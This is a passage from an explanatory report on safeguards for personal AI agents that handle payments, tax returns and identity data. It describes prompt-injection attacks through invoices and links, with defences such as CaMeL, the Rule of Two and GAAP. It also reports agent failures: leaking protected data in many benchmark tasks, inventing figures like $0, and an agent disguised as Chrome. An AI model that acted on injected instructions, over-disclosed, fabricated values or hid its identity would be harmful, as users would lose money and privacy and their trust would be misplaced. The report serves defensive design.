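3. When a line requires reading the invoice, the software gives the text to another model, which has no tools. That model can only fill in specified fields, such as a total and an account number.
4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may see it. If it calculates a new value from labelled ones, the new value inherits their labels.
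5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against fixed policies. For example, a policy might require that the account number for a transfer come from Ana or her list of approved payees. If it came from an email, the software blocks the payment or asks her.

Suppose someone hides an instruction in the invoice to email Ana's tax return to another address. The planning model never reads the instruction, and the reading model can't send email. The program has no step for sending a tax return, and nothing in the invoice can add one.

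A fixed plan does not protect the values it uses, however. A thief could still put his own account number in the invoice, and the program would carry it to the payment step. The labels and policies are meant to stop this by enforcing, in effect, the rule that third-party content cannot change a payee. They would also catch the changed bank details, however convincing the email was.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone has to write the policies, and if they are too strict, Ana will get so many questions that she stops reading the questions. The design also works poorly when the plan depends on what the agent reads. If Ana asks it to follow whatever instructions are in her accountant's email, the planning model can't write the program without seeing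 the email.

A false fact can also pass every check if it has no effect on the plan or the payee. If Ana hadn't asked for a comparison with her quote, an invoice inflated to $1,940 could reach her approval screen. CaMeL's guarantees cover only what its policies cover, but they hold even when the reading model accepts everything in the invoice as true.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a simpler rule for developers, the Agents Rule of Two. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

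- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. To steal data, an attacker needs untrusted content to reach the agent, private data to take and external communication to send it out. If a task needs all three, Meta calls for human supervision or another reliable check on the agent's actions.

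Ana's agent has all three properties whenever it reads an invoice and pays it, and so does almost any useful personal agent. The rule limits each session, so a provider can follow it by dividing the work, without giving up the product or sending Ana a long series of approval requests. In one session, the agent reads Ana's email but can't send, browse or pay. It produces a list of bills with fixed fields for the company, amount and due date. In another session, the agent has the bank connection and the card but sees only that list. The fields must not allow free text, because an instruction in a "notes" field could reach the paying session. The program should take the account number from Ana's approved payees, not from the list.

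Opening a link is also an outside action, because it sends the web address to the site's owner, and an attacker can get the agent to put private data in that address. OpenAI's countermeasure, Safe Url, checks whether the agent is about to transmit information from the conversation. If so, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. A provider that wants the email session to have no contact with the outside should therefore also stop it from loading images and links in messages.

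An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. An agent that reads web pages and posts comments but has no private data could spread a scam. An agent that sees no untrusted input could misunderstand Ana and pay the wrong company. The Rule of Two limits only the harm from prompt injection, so Ana's agent still needs the spending caps and approval screens to guard against its own mistakes.

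## Identity and tax data

Ana's agent could expose her Social Security number even without an attacker, by giving it to someone who asks for it but doesn't need it. Spending caps don't prevent this because no money moves, so the agent needs a rule about what it may disclose.

### The disclosure rule

The agent should share only the data the recipient needs for the specific purpose (data minimisation), and only if sharing it fits the norms of the setting in which someone provided it (contextual integrity).

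Data minimisation is a core principle of many privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Companies have weakened it by defining their purposes as broadly as "improving services", according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent could apply it more strictly, because its purpose is the task its user set. This is hard, according to the paper, because a request in ordinary language rarely specifies which data it requires, data from one step stays in the model's context for the next, and an agent often needs broad access before it can identify the data it needs.

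Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. It describes a flow by the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the data moves, such as confidentiality or a legal duty. Ana's employer reports her wages to the IRS because the law requires it, but it would violate the norms of employment if it sent the same figure to her landlord without asking her.

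Contextual integrity and data minimisation usually agree, but sharing data can be customary and still unnecessary. Many landlords ask applicants for full payslips, and this might be acceptable under contextual integrity because it is normal. But a landlord who wants to know whether Ana earns $5,000 a month doesn't need to see her pension contributions, so under data minimisation her agent should black them out. Sharing data can also be necessary for a task but break the confidence in which someone provided it.

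Each principle also covers a weakness in the other. Norms can be bad. If every landlord in a city demanded too much information, the demand would start to look normal. Necessity depends on how someone describes the task, and a recipient can make almost any data necessary by putting it on a form. An agent that applies both principles will sometimes have to ask Ana about harmless data, but that is a much smaller problem for her than a leaked social security number.

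### A landlord who asks before the viewing

Suppose Ana tells her agent to arrange a viewing of an apartment, and the landlord's online form asks for her name, phone number and social security number. The landlord needs only her name and phone number to arrange a time. Landlords commonly use social security numbers to check an applicant's credit, but Ana hasn't applied for anything yet, so the request for hers fails both tests.

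The agent should leave out Ana's social security number, fill in the other fields and offer to discuss a credit check if she applies. If the form won't accept a blank, the agent should contact the landlord another way or tell Ana. It must not invent a number, because that would be a false statement and the number might belong to someone else. Fake rental listings are a common way to collect social security numbers, but the agent should respond the same way to an honest landlord.

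Once Ana applies, the credit check is a legitimate reason to ask for her number. The landlord may not need to see it, though, because some screening services let applicants enter it in the service's own form and send the landlord only a report. The agent should suggest this first. If the landlord refuses, Ana has to decide whether to share the number, because US federal law doesn't generally stop a private landlord from asking for it or from turning down an applicant who withholds it.

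Software could help spot such requests. Participants in a privacy hackathon held by OpenAI (2026) proposed a browser extension that compares each field of a form with the form's purpose and warns the user before she submits it. The extension was only a prototype, and OpenAI did not endorse it.

### Data about Ana's partner

The rental application also asks for the household's income. Ana's agent can find Ben's salary in an email he sent her about their budget. The application is incomplete without it, so data minimisation allows the agent to include it. But Ben told Ana his salary so they could plan their spending, and he has not agreed to tell a landlord. Contextual integrity therefore rules out sharing it, even though Ana has given the agent access to her inbox.

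The agent should leave the field empty and ask Ana to check with Ben. If she says he agrees, the agent can accept her word, because she could type in the figure herself and she would have to answer to him. But Ben should enter his social security number himself, because a leak could harm him for decades.

This doesn't make everything about Ben confidential. A landlord needs to know who will live in the apartment, and Ben would expect Ana to give his name.

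### How often agents disclose too much

*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested five models on 389 tasks that involved email, chat, calendars and other services. The services were real software filled with invented records, including diagnoses, salaries and tax details. On average, the agents disclosed at least one protected item in 46.8% of tasks. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, at 33.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the highest, at 58.8%. Instructing the agents to protect privacy reduced the average only to 43.0%.

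A separate check worked much better. In this arrangement, a second model reads what the agent has read and lists the information flows it finds, using the five elements of contextual integrity. Before the agent sends anything, the second model lets each item through, replaces it with something more general or blocks it. Wang and Zhang ran this check with three different rules:

| Condition | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
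|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Check for data that identifies other people | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Check for data the task does not need | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Check for flows that break contextual integrity | 17.8% | 2.59 |

Contextual integrity beat data minimisation by less than two percentage points. When Wang and Zhang gave the agents the same rules as instructions, without the external check, the average leak rate was still 40.7% and contextual integrity was no longer the best. Having something outside the agent to enforce the rules evidently matters more than which of the two principles they follow.

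The agents also read far more than they disclosed. Without protection, 79.2% of the protected items entered the model's context, and the best check reduced this only to 74.2%. Some of this is unavoidable, since one email may contain both a fact the task needs and one it doesn't. But an item in the context can leak later, so *PrivacySkills* (2026) tests whether agents avoid opening unnecessary personal data.

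These rates may overestimate how often current agents leak data, because the study tested models that are no longer the best. The study also used other models to identify leaks, and nobody had yet compared their results with human judgments. Still, a leak rate of 17.8% with the best check is too high for an agent with access to a tax folder.

### Keeping credentials out of the model's context

Data minimisation is strictest for credentials, because the model can use a password without knowing it. The program around the model can store the password. The model then writes only "sign in to the electricity company", and the program checks the website's address and fills in the password. ChatGPT Wallet does something similar for card numbers with payment tokens.

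A password is at risk for as long as it is in the model's context. An injected instruction could get the model to send it somewhere, or the model could enter it in the wrong field. If the agent also saves the password to memory, it could appear in an unrelated task months later. OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* tells users not to enter card numbers, security codes or PINs in conversations or files.

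An AI agent's provider can store a password that the model never sees. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon alleges Muse, Meta's personal agent, appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Both companies could be right. Separate storage protects a password from the model's mistakes, but the user still has to trust the provider's security.

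Credentials also reach the model by accident, for example when a one-time code appears in an email. *Minim* (2026) describes a filter that scores each element of a page by how sensitive it is and how necessary it is for the task, then removes or disguises elements before the agent sees the page. The test pages had one-time codes and password prompts added to them. For Ana's inbox, a simpler rule that hides any message containing a sign-in code would catch most cases.

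The same method works for identity data. If a form really needs Ana's social security number, the model can write a placeholder and let the program insert the number.

### GAAP: asking before each new disclosure

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system that works this way for all private data. They call it GAAP, for Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy. Suppose Ana uses it to apply for the apartment:

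1. She refers to her data by name, as in "Apply using my date of birth and my social security number", and does not type the values.
2. As in CaMeL, the model writes a plan, and ordinary software runs it with labels on the data. The plan contains only the names, and the software fetches the values from a private database.
3. Before each tool call, the software works out who would receive which data. For an email, that includes the person it is addressed to. It then checks whether Ana has allowed that person to have that item, and asks her if she has never decided.
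4. It records the disclosure. If the landlord's website later returns a confirmation, the software assumes that the confirmation may contain her social security number, so forwarding it to a friend would need permission too.

GAAP treats the company that runs the model as another outside party, so the model receives a value only if Ana allows it. Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets the model revise its plan after it gets some results, and it keeps a record of disclosures from one task to the next. It also doesn't rely on the model or the user's request being free of attacks.

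Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none got private data out of GAAP. Each of the seven attacks made an undefended agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol leak data in some tasks. Two other defences, both of which rely on a model's judgement, each failed against five of the attacks.

The protection had little effect on the agent's ability to complete tasks. GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the undefended agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo, but 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark where tasks take unexpected turns. On both benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure.

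GAAP is slow, however, and it makes the model more expensive to run. On the two benchmarks, an average task took 188 seconds instead of 28, and the model cost 2.9 times as much, or about $0.51 a task instead of $0.18 over 157 tasks. In a separate run of 100 tasks, the user had to answer 1.5 questions per task, down from 3.8 when GAAP could not remember earlier answers. At the $0.50 per interruption assumed earlier, those 1.5 questions would cost Ana $0.75 a task, more than twice the extra cost of the model.

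GAAP's permissions are also too broad for identity data. Each one specifies an item and a recipient, but not a purpose. If Ana lets the agent send her accountant her social security number for this year's return, the agent may send it to the accountant again for another reason. GAAP lets her choose "just once", which should be the default for identity data.

GAAP guarantees only that Ana has approved each disclosure, not that the disclosure is sensible. If she is tired of questions and approves the landlord's early request, GAAP will send the number. Her agent should therefore apply the disclosure rule before asking her, and tell her when a recipient doesn't seem to need the information it requests.

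### Five jobs in one tax return

A tax return discloses Ana's identity data and is also a statement she makes to the government. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) cites an IRS estimate that the average American spends 13 hours and $270 on filing. An agent could save Ana much of that time and money, but "do my taxes" combines five jobs that need different kinds of authority.

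| Job | What it involves | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | Finding wage statements, bank interest and receipts | The agent |
| Computing | Applying the form's rules to the figures | Tested tax software, which the agent runs |
| Choosing a treatment | Deciding how the law applies to unclear facts | Ana, after the agent explains the options |
| Signing | Declaring under penalty of perjury that the return is true | Ana |
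| Filing | Sending the signed return to the IRS | The agent, if nothing has changed since Ana signed |

Choosing a tax treatment is a separate step from computing the tax, though people often confuse the two. Ana is unmarried and has a son, so she might qualify as a "head of household". This would raise her standard deduction for 2026 from $16,100 to $24,150, but to qualify she generally must have paid more than half the cost of keeping up her home. She splits the rent with Ben, so the answer may depend on who pays for food and repairs. Ana's agent should explain the test, add up the costs it can find and ask her about the rest, rather than claim the status just to get the largest refund.

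### Signing and filing

When Ana signs the return, she declares that she has examined it and that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. Wilfully signing a false return is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison. The agent can't make this declaration for her, because it concerns what she knows and believes.

The electronic signature does little to stop the agent from signing Ana's tax return without her authority. When Ana files with ordinary tax software, she signs by choosing a five-digit PIN. She then proves her identity with her date of birth and a figure from last year's return, usually her adjusted gross income. Both are in her tax folder, which the agent can read, so it could sign as Ana and the IRS could not tell that she hadn't signed herself.

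People who use a professional preparer can sign Form 8879, which authorises the firm to enter their PIN for them. The form shows the main figures, including total tax and the refund or amount due, and the client signs it after reviewing the return. If the tax or the refund later changes by more than $14, or income by more than $50, the firm needs a new signature. This works much like the payment approvals described earlier, with a small tolerance for changes.

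Form 8879 can't authorise a personal agent, because it covers only firms that the IRS has accepted as e-file providers. A power of attorney can't either, because it allows only another person to sign the return, and only in limited circumstances such as illness or a long absence abroad. So Ana has to review the finished return and enter the PIN herself, in a field the model can't fill.

Ana can also block unauthorised filing with an identity protection PIN, a six-digit number that the IRS issues each year to taxpayers who ask for one. The IRS rejects an electronic return under her social security number if this PIN is missing or wrong. The PIN is meant to stop thieves, but it works equally well against an agent that files too early. She should get one for herself and one for her son, keep both out of the tax folder and her email, and type them in when she signs. The IRS tells taxpayers to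 give the number only to their tax preparer, and an agent that helps her fill in her own return doesn't need it.

### Preparers' duty of confidentiality

US law makes it a crime for a tax return preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's return information, or to use it for anything except preparing returns, unless the client consents or an exception applies. The maximum penalty is normally a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Valid consent generally has to identify the information, the recipient and the purpose, which is close to how contextual integrity describes an information flow.

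The law applies to people and companies, so it may bind an agent's provider but can't bind the agent itself. Under Treasury regulations, preparers include businesses that help prepare tax returns and those that develop software for preparing or filing them. A provider that sells a tax feature probably fits this definition. The regulations date mainly from 2008 and don't address general-purpose agents, so it is less clear whether a provider becomes a preparer when such an agent fills in a tax form at a user's request.

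Providers should assume the rule applies. They should then keep Ana's return out of ad targeting and training data, and her agent should not open it for unrelated tasks. The rule doesn't restrict Ana. If she tells the agent to send last year's return to a mortgage lender, it may do so, but it should leave out her son's social security number if the lender doesn't need it.

### How accurately models complete a return

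The best models correctly computed less than a third of the returns in *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a set of 51 test cases from the tax software company Column Tax. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on returns from the same benchmark, updated for tax year 2025. A return counts as correct only if every line is right.

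| Model | Computing the return directly | With web search | Writing and testing a program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |

The last column shows the better of two methods for each model. In the method Han and colleagues designed, the model turns each line of the tax forms into a small function, based on the official instructions. Software runs these functions on sample returns with known answers and compares every line. The model rewrites only the functions that gave a wrong result, and the researchers then test the finished program on returns not used during development. In the other method, the model debugs the program as a whole when it fails.

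Judging by the percentages, the programs were tested on 40 returns and the direct attempts on 50, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. For tax year 2024, the first program GPT-6 wrote got all 51 returns right.

Direct computation fails so often because a tax return has many lines that depend on one another. With web search, GPT-6 got 88.6% of individual lines right, but a third of its returns contained an error. Ana's agent should therefore enter her figures in tested software and show her the result, and never work out her tax in its own text.

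A program can get a perfect score on these tests and still be wrong. The test returns covered about 73% of the branches in the tax rules, so a mistake in a rare case could go unnoticed. Han and colleagues also compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program and found seven that behaved differently. Six of the differences were due to the model's errors, and the seventh was due to a mistake in the reference program.

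The benchmark also supplies every input, so it does not test whether an agent can find all of Ana's income or recognise that her filing status is in doubt.

### A figure the agent could guess

Suppose the interest statement from an old savings account is missing. Last year the interest was $212. The agent could finish the return by entering $212 again or by entering $0, and Ana would probably not notice either.

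*MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that use a person's computer, lists invented personal details among the agents' failures. Stanley and colleagues saw a similar failure in a variant of GAAP that required answers in a strict format. When a model was asked to add up prices from a website that returned an error page, it answered $0. A form field that accepts only numbers could likewise lead Ana's agent to make one up.

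The agent should first look for the real figure, perhaps in the account's monthly statements. If twelve statements show interest that adds up to $198.40, it can propose that amount and tell Ana where it came from. If it can't find the statements, it should leave the line unfinished and ask her to get the document from the bank. She can request an extension to file until October, but she would still have to pay any tax by the April deadline.

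A taxpayer can legitimately estimate her wages if her employer never sends a wage statement. The IRS has a substitute form for this, on which she explains how she arrived at the figures, so the IRS knows they are estimates. A guess entered in an ordinary field would look like a fact, and Ana would be swearing that it was true.

### Income Ana wants left out

Ana earned $2,300 in cash from weekend photography and tells her agent to leave it off the return. The agent should first find out whether she has a lawful reason. Perhaps $500 of it was a birthday gift, which she doesn't have to report as income. If it was all payment for work, the agent should tell her that it is taxable even if no client sent her a form, and that she can deduct her expenses.

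If the user still wants to omit the income, the agent should refuse to complete the return and must tell her so plainly. Adding the income without telling her would make a statement in her name that she hadn't agreed to, and pretending that the software had failed would be a lie. The agent can still give her copies of her own documents.

The agent's general duty to follow the user's instructions doesn't extend to knowingly preparing a false statement, just as an accountant's duty to a client doesn't. This holds even though Ana alone signs the return, which arguably makes its truth her responsibility. Ordinary tax software would accept whatever she typed, but it has no information about the photography, whereas the agent does.

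The agent should not report her to the IRS either. Treasury rules require a tax professional who learns of an omission to tell the client about it and explain the consequences, but they don't require the professional to tell the government. The agent might also have misunderstood a deposit. And people would stop giving their records to software that might report them.

### A check that expects Ana's face or a code

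To find out whether last year's payment arrived, the agent needs Ana's online IRS account. Setting one up can require a photo of her passport or driving licence and a live picture of her face. The agent has a scan of her passport and could probably find photos of her, but it must not use them to pass the check. The check is meant to establish that Ana is present, so the agent would be falsely stating that she is. It should stop, tell her which site requires the check and why, and let her complete it on her own device.

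One-time codes are more tempting to use because the agent can often read them in Ana's email. A bank sends a code to check that the customer is present, in addition to checking the password. If the agent supplies both, the code adds almost no protection, and anyone who takes control of the agent can pass both checks. Ana should type the code into the bank's page herself, not into the conversation.

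Some emailed codes show only that someone controls the inbox. If Ana asks her agent to open an account with a hardware shop, and the shop sends a code to confirm the email address, the agent may enter it because she has let it use the inbox and has asked for the account. It may not enter codes for banks, tax accounts or anything that changes her security settings.

An agent also has to plan for interruptions such as a request for a one-time code. In one GAAP test, the model's plan prohibited repeating a checkout, which is a sensible way to avoid paying twice. The shop then asked for a code and a second attempt, and the agent never finished the purchase. It should have paused for the user when the shop made the request.

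### When the agent must identify itself

Websites and people may think they are dealing with Ana herself when they are dealing with her agent, and a face check is an extreme case of this more common problem. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop, has produced the leading US decision on agents that use customers' accounts. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) said it requires AI agents to act transparently in its store and accused the company of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon then sued under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts.

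On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order. It held that the agent is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical design that mattered to the ruling. Comet runs on the user's own machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, so those servers never contact Amazon directly. The court left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

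The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider's servers communicate directly with the website. Dots browse from the cloud, so they may not get the same protection. The decision also covered only a preliminary order, and the case continues.

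The ruling also doesn't give users a right to send agents wherever they like. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, according to a footnote that the law professor Eric Goldman quotes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Ana could therefore lose her account, or perhaps face a claim for breach of contract, because of how her agent behaves. In September, Amazon blocked Muse and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, and Constantin reports that both moves rely on contract law. Amazon objects to Muse partly because the agent doesn't identify itself.

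California prohibits using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers whose AI systems interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

Ana's agent should go somewhat further than these laws. It should identify itself as an AI agent to any person it writes to on her behalf, to any website whose terms require it, and to anyone who asks. An email to the landlord could begin, "I am an AI agent writing for Ana." The landlord can then decide whether to accept the agent's word on her income or wait to hear from her. The agent should never claim to be a different browser or tick a box that says "I am human".

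A reasonable objection to this is that a shop that can recognise agents can block them or show them higher prices, even when the agent is doing what its customer wants. The blog Educated Guesswork separates Amazon's complaint about Comet's disguise from its complaints that Comet has security flaws and that users miss out on personalised shopping. The complaint about personalised shopping concerns Amazon's commercial interests at least as much as the customer's. Regulators may eventually have to limit when a dominant shop can refuse an agent.

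Until then, disguising the agent would expose Ana to a risk she may not know about. If Amazon blocks her agent, the agent should tell her, offer to look for the product elsewhere, and let her place the Amazon order herself if she still wants it.

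## When the user is being deceived

Suppose a man phones Ana and says he works in her bank's fraud department. He tells her that thieves have got into her savings account and she must move the money to a "safe account" before they take it. Ana tells her agent, "Transfer my $9,000 of savings to this account now." The instruction really is hers. The approval screen will show the correct payee and amount, she will approve the transfer with her fingerprint, and the caller will have her money within seconds.

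Asking Ana to confirm the payment doesn't help, because she believes the caller.

### Authorised payment scams

The British term for this is authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks account holders into sending the money themselves. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, divides victims into those who meant to pay someone genuine but sent the money to a thief, and those who paid the person they intended, who turned out to be a fraud. Ana is in the first group, and victims of fake investments are in the second.

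British victims lost £576.4 million to authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. They lost another £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). Most people who report an impostor have lost nothing, and Quartz (2026) gives a median loss of $700 among the rest. But some losses are ruinous. Among people aged 60 and over, individual reported losses of more than $100,000 totaled $55 million in 2020 and $445 million in 2024, according to the FTC.

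The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) explains that callers keep victims on the phone partly to stop them from talking to a calmer friend or relative. Ana's agent may be her only other source of advice during the call.

### How banks respond

Banks try to interrupt such payments in several ways:

- **Tailored warnings.** The bank asks what the payment is for and shows a warning about the scam that fits the answer.
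- **Questions.** For riskier payments, a specialist phones the customer. Banks call this "breaking the spell".
- **Delays and holds.** Since October 2024, a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud may delay an outgoing payment by up to 72 hours more than normal. US brokerages may hold a withdrawal for 15 business days, and sometimes longer, if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older or has an impairment.
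- **Trusted contacts.** US brokerages must also make a reasonable effort to get the name of someone they can call about suspected exploitation. This person gets no power over the account.

An agent can accidentally defeat the first two measures. If it fills in the bank's payment form, it may choose "home improvement" as the purpose and click past the warning, so Ana never sees it. The agent should show her every fraud warning word for word and let her answer the bank's questions. Scammers often coach victims to lie to their banks. If Ana tells the agent to say that the $9,000 is for a new kitchen, it should refuse and tell her that a real bank employee would never ask her to deceive the bank.

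Britain also makes banks pay for many of the scams they fail to stop. The victim's bank must normally refund an eligible payment within five business days, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100. It can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a relevant warning, unless the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. The rules exclude international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

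The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in claims that met the rules, and banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Ana's American bank would probably owe her nothing, since she authorised the transfer.

### Whether these measures reduce losses

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared scams in the first year of the British rules with those in 2023. The value of scams sent through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, was about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This suggests making banks liable changed their behaviour,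 although firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway.

UK Finance reported rising losses in the same period, partly because it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, which may be long after the payment. UK Finance objects that Frontier's method misses romance and investment scams, which victims are slow to recognise. The delay explains less of the increase in 2026, when 69% of cases were purchase scams, which victims notice quickly. Some of the early improvement may therefore have faded. Criminals also seem to have moved to payments the rules don't cover, since losses on international transfers rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025.

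There is much less evidence about individual measures. One firm told Frontier that after it introduced holds, better monitoring and clearer warnings, its losses were about half what it had forecast, but it introduced all three at once. Frontier also left the law on delayed payments out of its evaluation.

The best evidence that warnings work comes from scams like the one against Ana, in which criminals pose as the police or a bank. These cases fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. UK Finance attributes the fall mainly to publicity and to warnings during payment, though name checks and better monitoring probably helped too. Over the same years, investment scams rose from 12,074 to 14,893, and UK Finance thinks victims who trust the payee tend to pay regardless of warnings. A warning seems to work best when it contradicts something specific the scammer has said. An example of such a warning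 is "your bank will never ask you to move money to a safe account".

Lloyds (2026), a large British bank, recorded 18% more bank and police impersonation scams in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, and the average loss roughly doubled to about £9,200.

### The argument for stepping in

The agent's job is to help Ana get what she wants. She wants to keep her savings, and she is transferring them only because she thinks this will protect them. If the agent can see that she will lose them instead, making the transfer would help the caller take her money.

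The agent may also have more information than the bank. The bank sees a customer moving her own money, but she has told the agent why. Unlike her, the agent is not frightened, and it can look through her recent transactions for the thefts the caller described and see that the new account belongs to a stranger.

One could object that an agent that acts on what Ana "really" wants does what OpenAI's Model Spec warns against. John Stuart Mill dealt with a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought a passer-by could pull a man back from a bridge known to be unsafe if there was no time to warn him. This wouldn't violate the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge was only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him decide.

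The agent should therefore work out whether Ana has a fact wrong or has different priorities from the ones it would choose for her. She is wrong about who is on the phone, and she would cancel the transfer herself if she knew. Giving her the means to find out doesn't replace her judgement.

### Autonomy and false alarms

The agent can be wrong too, and scams are rare. Faster Payments carries more than five billion payments a year, and UK Finance counted 486,050 scam payments among them in 2025, or about one in 10,000. An agent that caught 90% of scams and wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments would still raise more than 100 false alarms for every scam it caught, and users would soon ignore its warnings.

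How much evidence the agent needs depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose that holding Ana's $9,000 for a day would prevent the loss half the time if the payment was a scam, and would cost her $50 if it was honest. If p is the chance of a scam, the hold is worthwhile when

p × 0.5 × $9,000 > (1 − p) × $50,

which means when p is above about 1.1%. That is a low bar for a loss this large, but still around 100 times the average rate. A new payee alone doesn't reach it. If nearly all scams but only 5% of honest payments go to new payees, that sign raises the chance to about 0.2%. A caller who supplied the account number and told her to hurry raises it far above 1.1%, because honest payments hardly ever begin that way.

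The calculation leaves out the harm of letting software overrule its owner. An agent that could block Ana's payments would give its provider power over her money, and a thief or a spiteful acquaintance could abuse that power too. For example, someone could stop her rent payments by emailing the agent a false report that her landlord is a fraudster.

For this reason, the agent should do no more than refuse to make a payment itself. It should not freeze Ana's account, change her password or stop her from using the bank's website. This answers most of the objection, but less of it for a blind user who relies on the agent for all her banking. She needs another way to pay, such as the bank's phone line.

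### From a remark to a refusal

The agent's response should become firmer as the evidence gets stronger:

| Response | What the agent does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| State the concern | Adds a sentence to the approval screen | One weak sign, such as a large first payment |
| Ask | "Who gave you this account number?" | A sign that often has an innocent explanation, such as unusual urgency |
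| Suggest a check | Asks Ana to hang up and call a number she already has | The payment makes sense only if someone is who they say they are |
| Delay | Holds the payment while she checks, for a day at most | Several signs that fit a known scam, and a payment she can't get back |
| Decline | Refuses to send the payment and explains why | A story with no honest version, a failed check, or a request to lie to the bank |

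The agent doesn't have to go through these steps in order. It should first ask whose account the money is going to, because Ana might be moving her savings to an account she opened herself. If the caller gave her the account number, the agent should decline at once and explain why. It could write: "I haven't sent this. Banks never ask customers to move money to keep it safe. I see no unfamiliar payments from your savings. Please hang up and call the number on the back of your card."

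The earlier hard limit, which blocks any transfer above $500 to a new payee, would stop the $9,000 transfer. But if the agent only reported that the amount was over its limit, the caller would tell Ana to use the bank's website or have the agent send $500 eighteen times. The agent has to tell her why it suspects she is being deceived, and it must not split the payment.

Ana can strengthen the weaker responses in advance, when nobody is pressing her. She could set a 24-hour hold on first transfers above $2,000 and choose her sister as a trusted contact. The agent could then tell her sister that it is worried about a payment, without revealing Ana's balance. Her sister could not release or block the payment. Lifting the hold should also take 24 hours, or the caller will tell Ana to switch it off. This delay respects Ana's autonomy better than one the provider imposes, because she chose it.

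### An unwise investment

If Ana wants to put $6,000 of her $9,000 into shares in one small company, the agent should point out that she could lose most of it and would have only $3,000 left for emergencies. If she understands this and still wants the shares, the agent should buy them, provided it has authority to trade. It shouldn't repeat the warning each time she buys more.

If she wants to send the same $6,000 to an "investment platform" she found through an advertisement, the agent should respond differently, even if she is just as confident. It should check whether the firm is registered with US regulators and whether the website belongs to the registered firm, since scammers copy real names. A successful small withdrawal proves little, because fake platforms often allow small withdrawals to win the victim's trust. The agent should also look at the payments together, because British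 victims made nearly four payments on average in an investment scam and 9.7 in a romance scam, often starting small. If the firm isn't registered, the agent should decline to send the money, however many payments it has already made.

### A joint account

Suppose Ana and Ben share a bank account, and Ana tells the agent to move $5,000 from it to a new account in her name. Either holder of a US joint account can usually withdraw all of the money, so the bank will probably allow the transfer. Ben may have a claim to part of the money, and the agent can mention this, but it has no reason to think anyone has deceived Ana.

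The agent shouldn't tell Ben either. Ana may be preparing to leave him, and warning him could put her in danger. If a caller has told her to move the $5,000 to a "safe account", Ben could lose money too, and the agent can suggest that she talk to him before she sends it. The agent should contact him itself only if she has chosen him as a trusted contact.

### A relative who controls the agent

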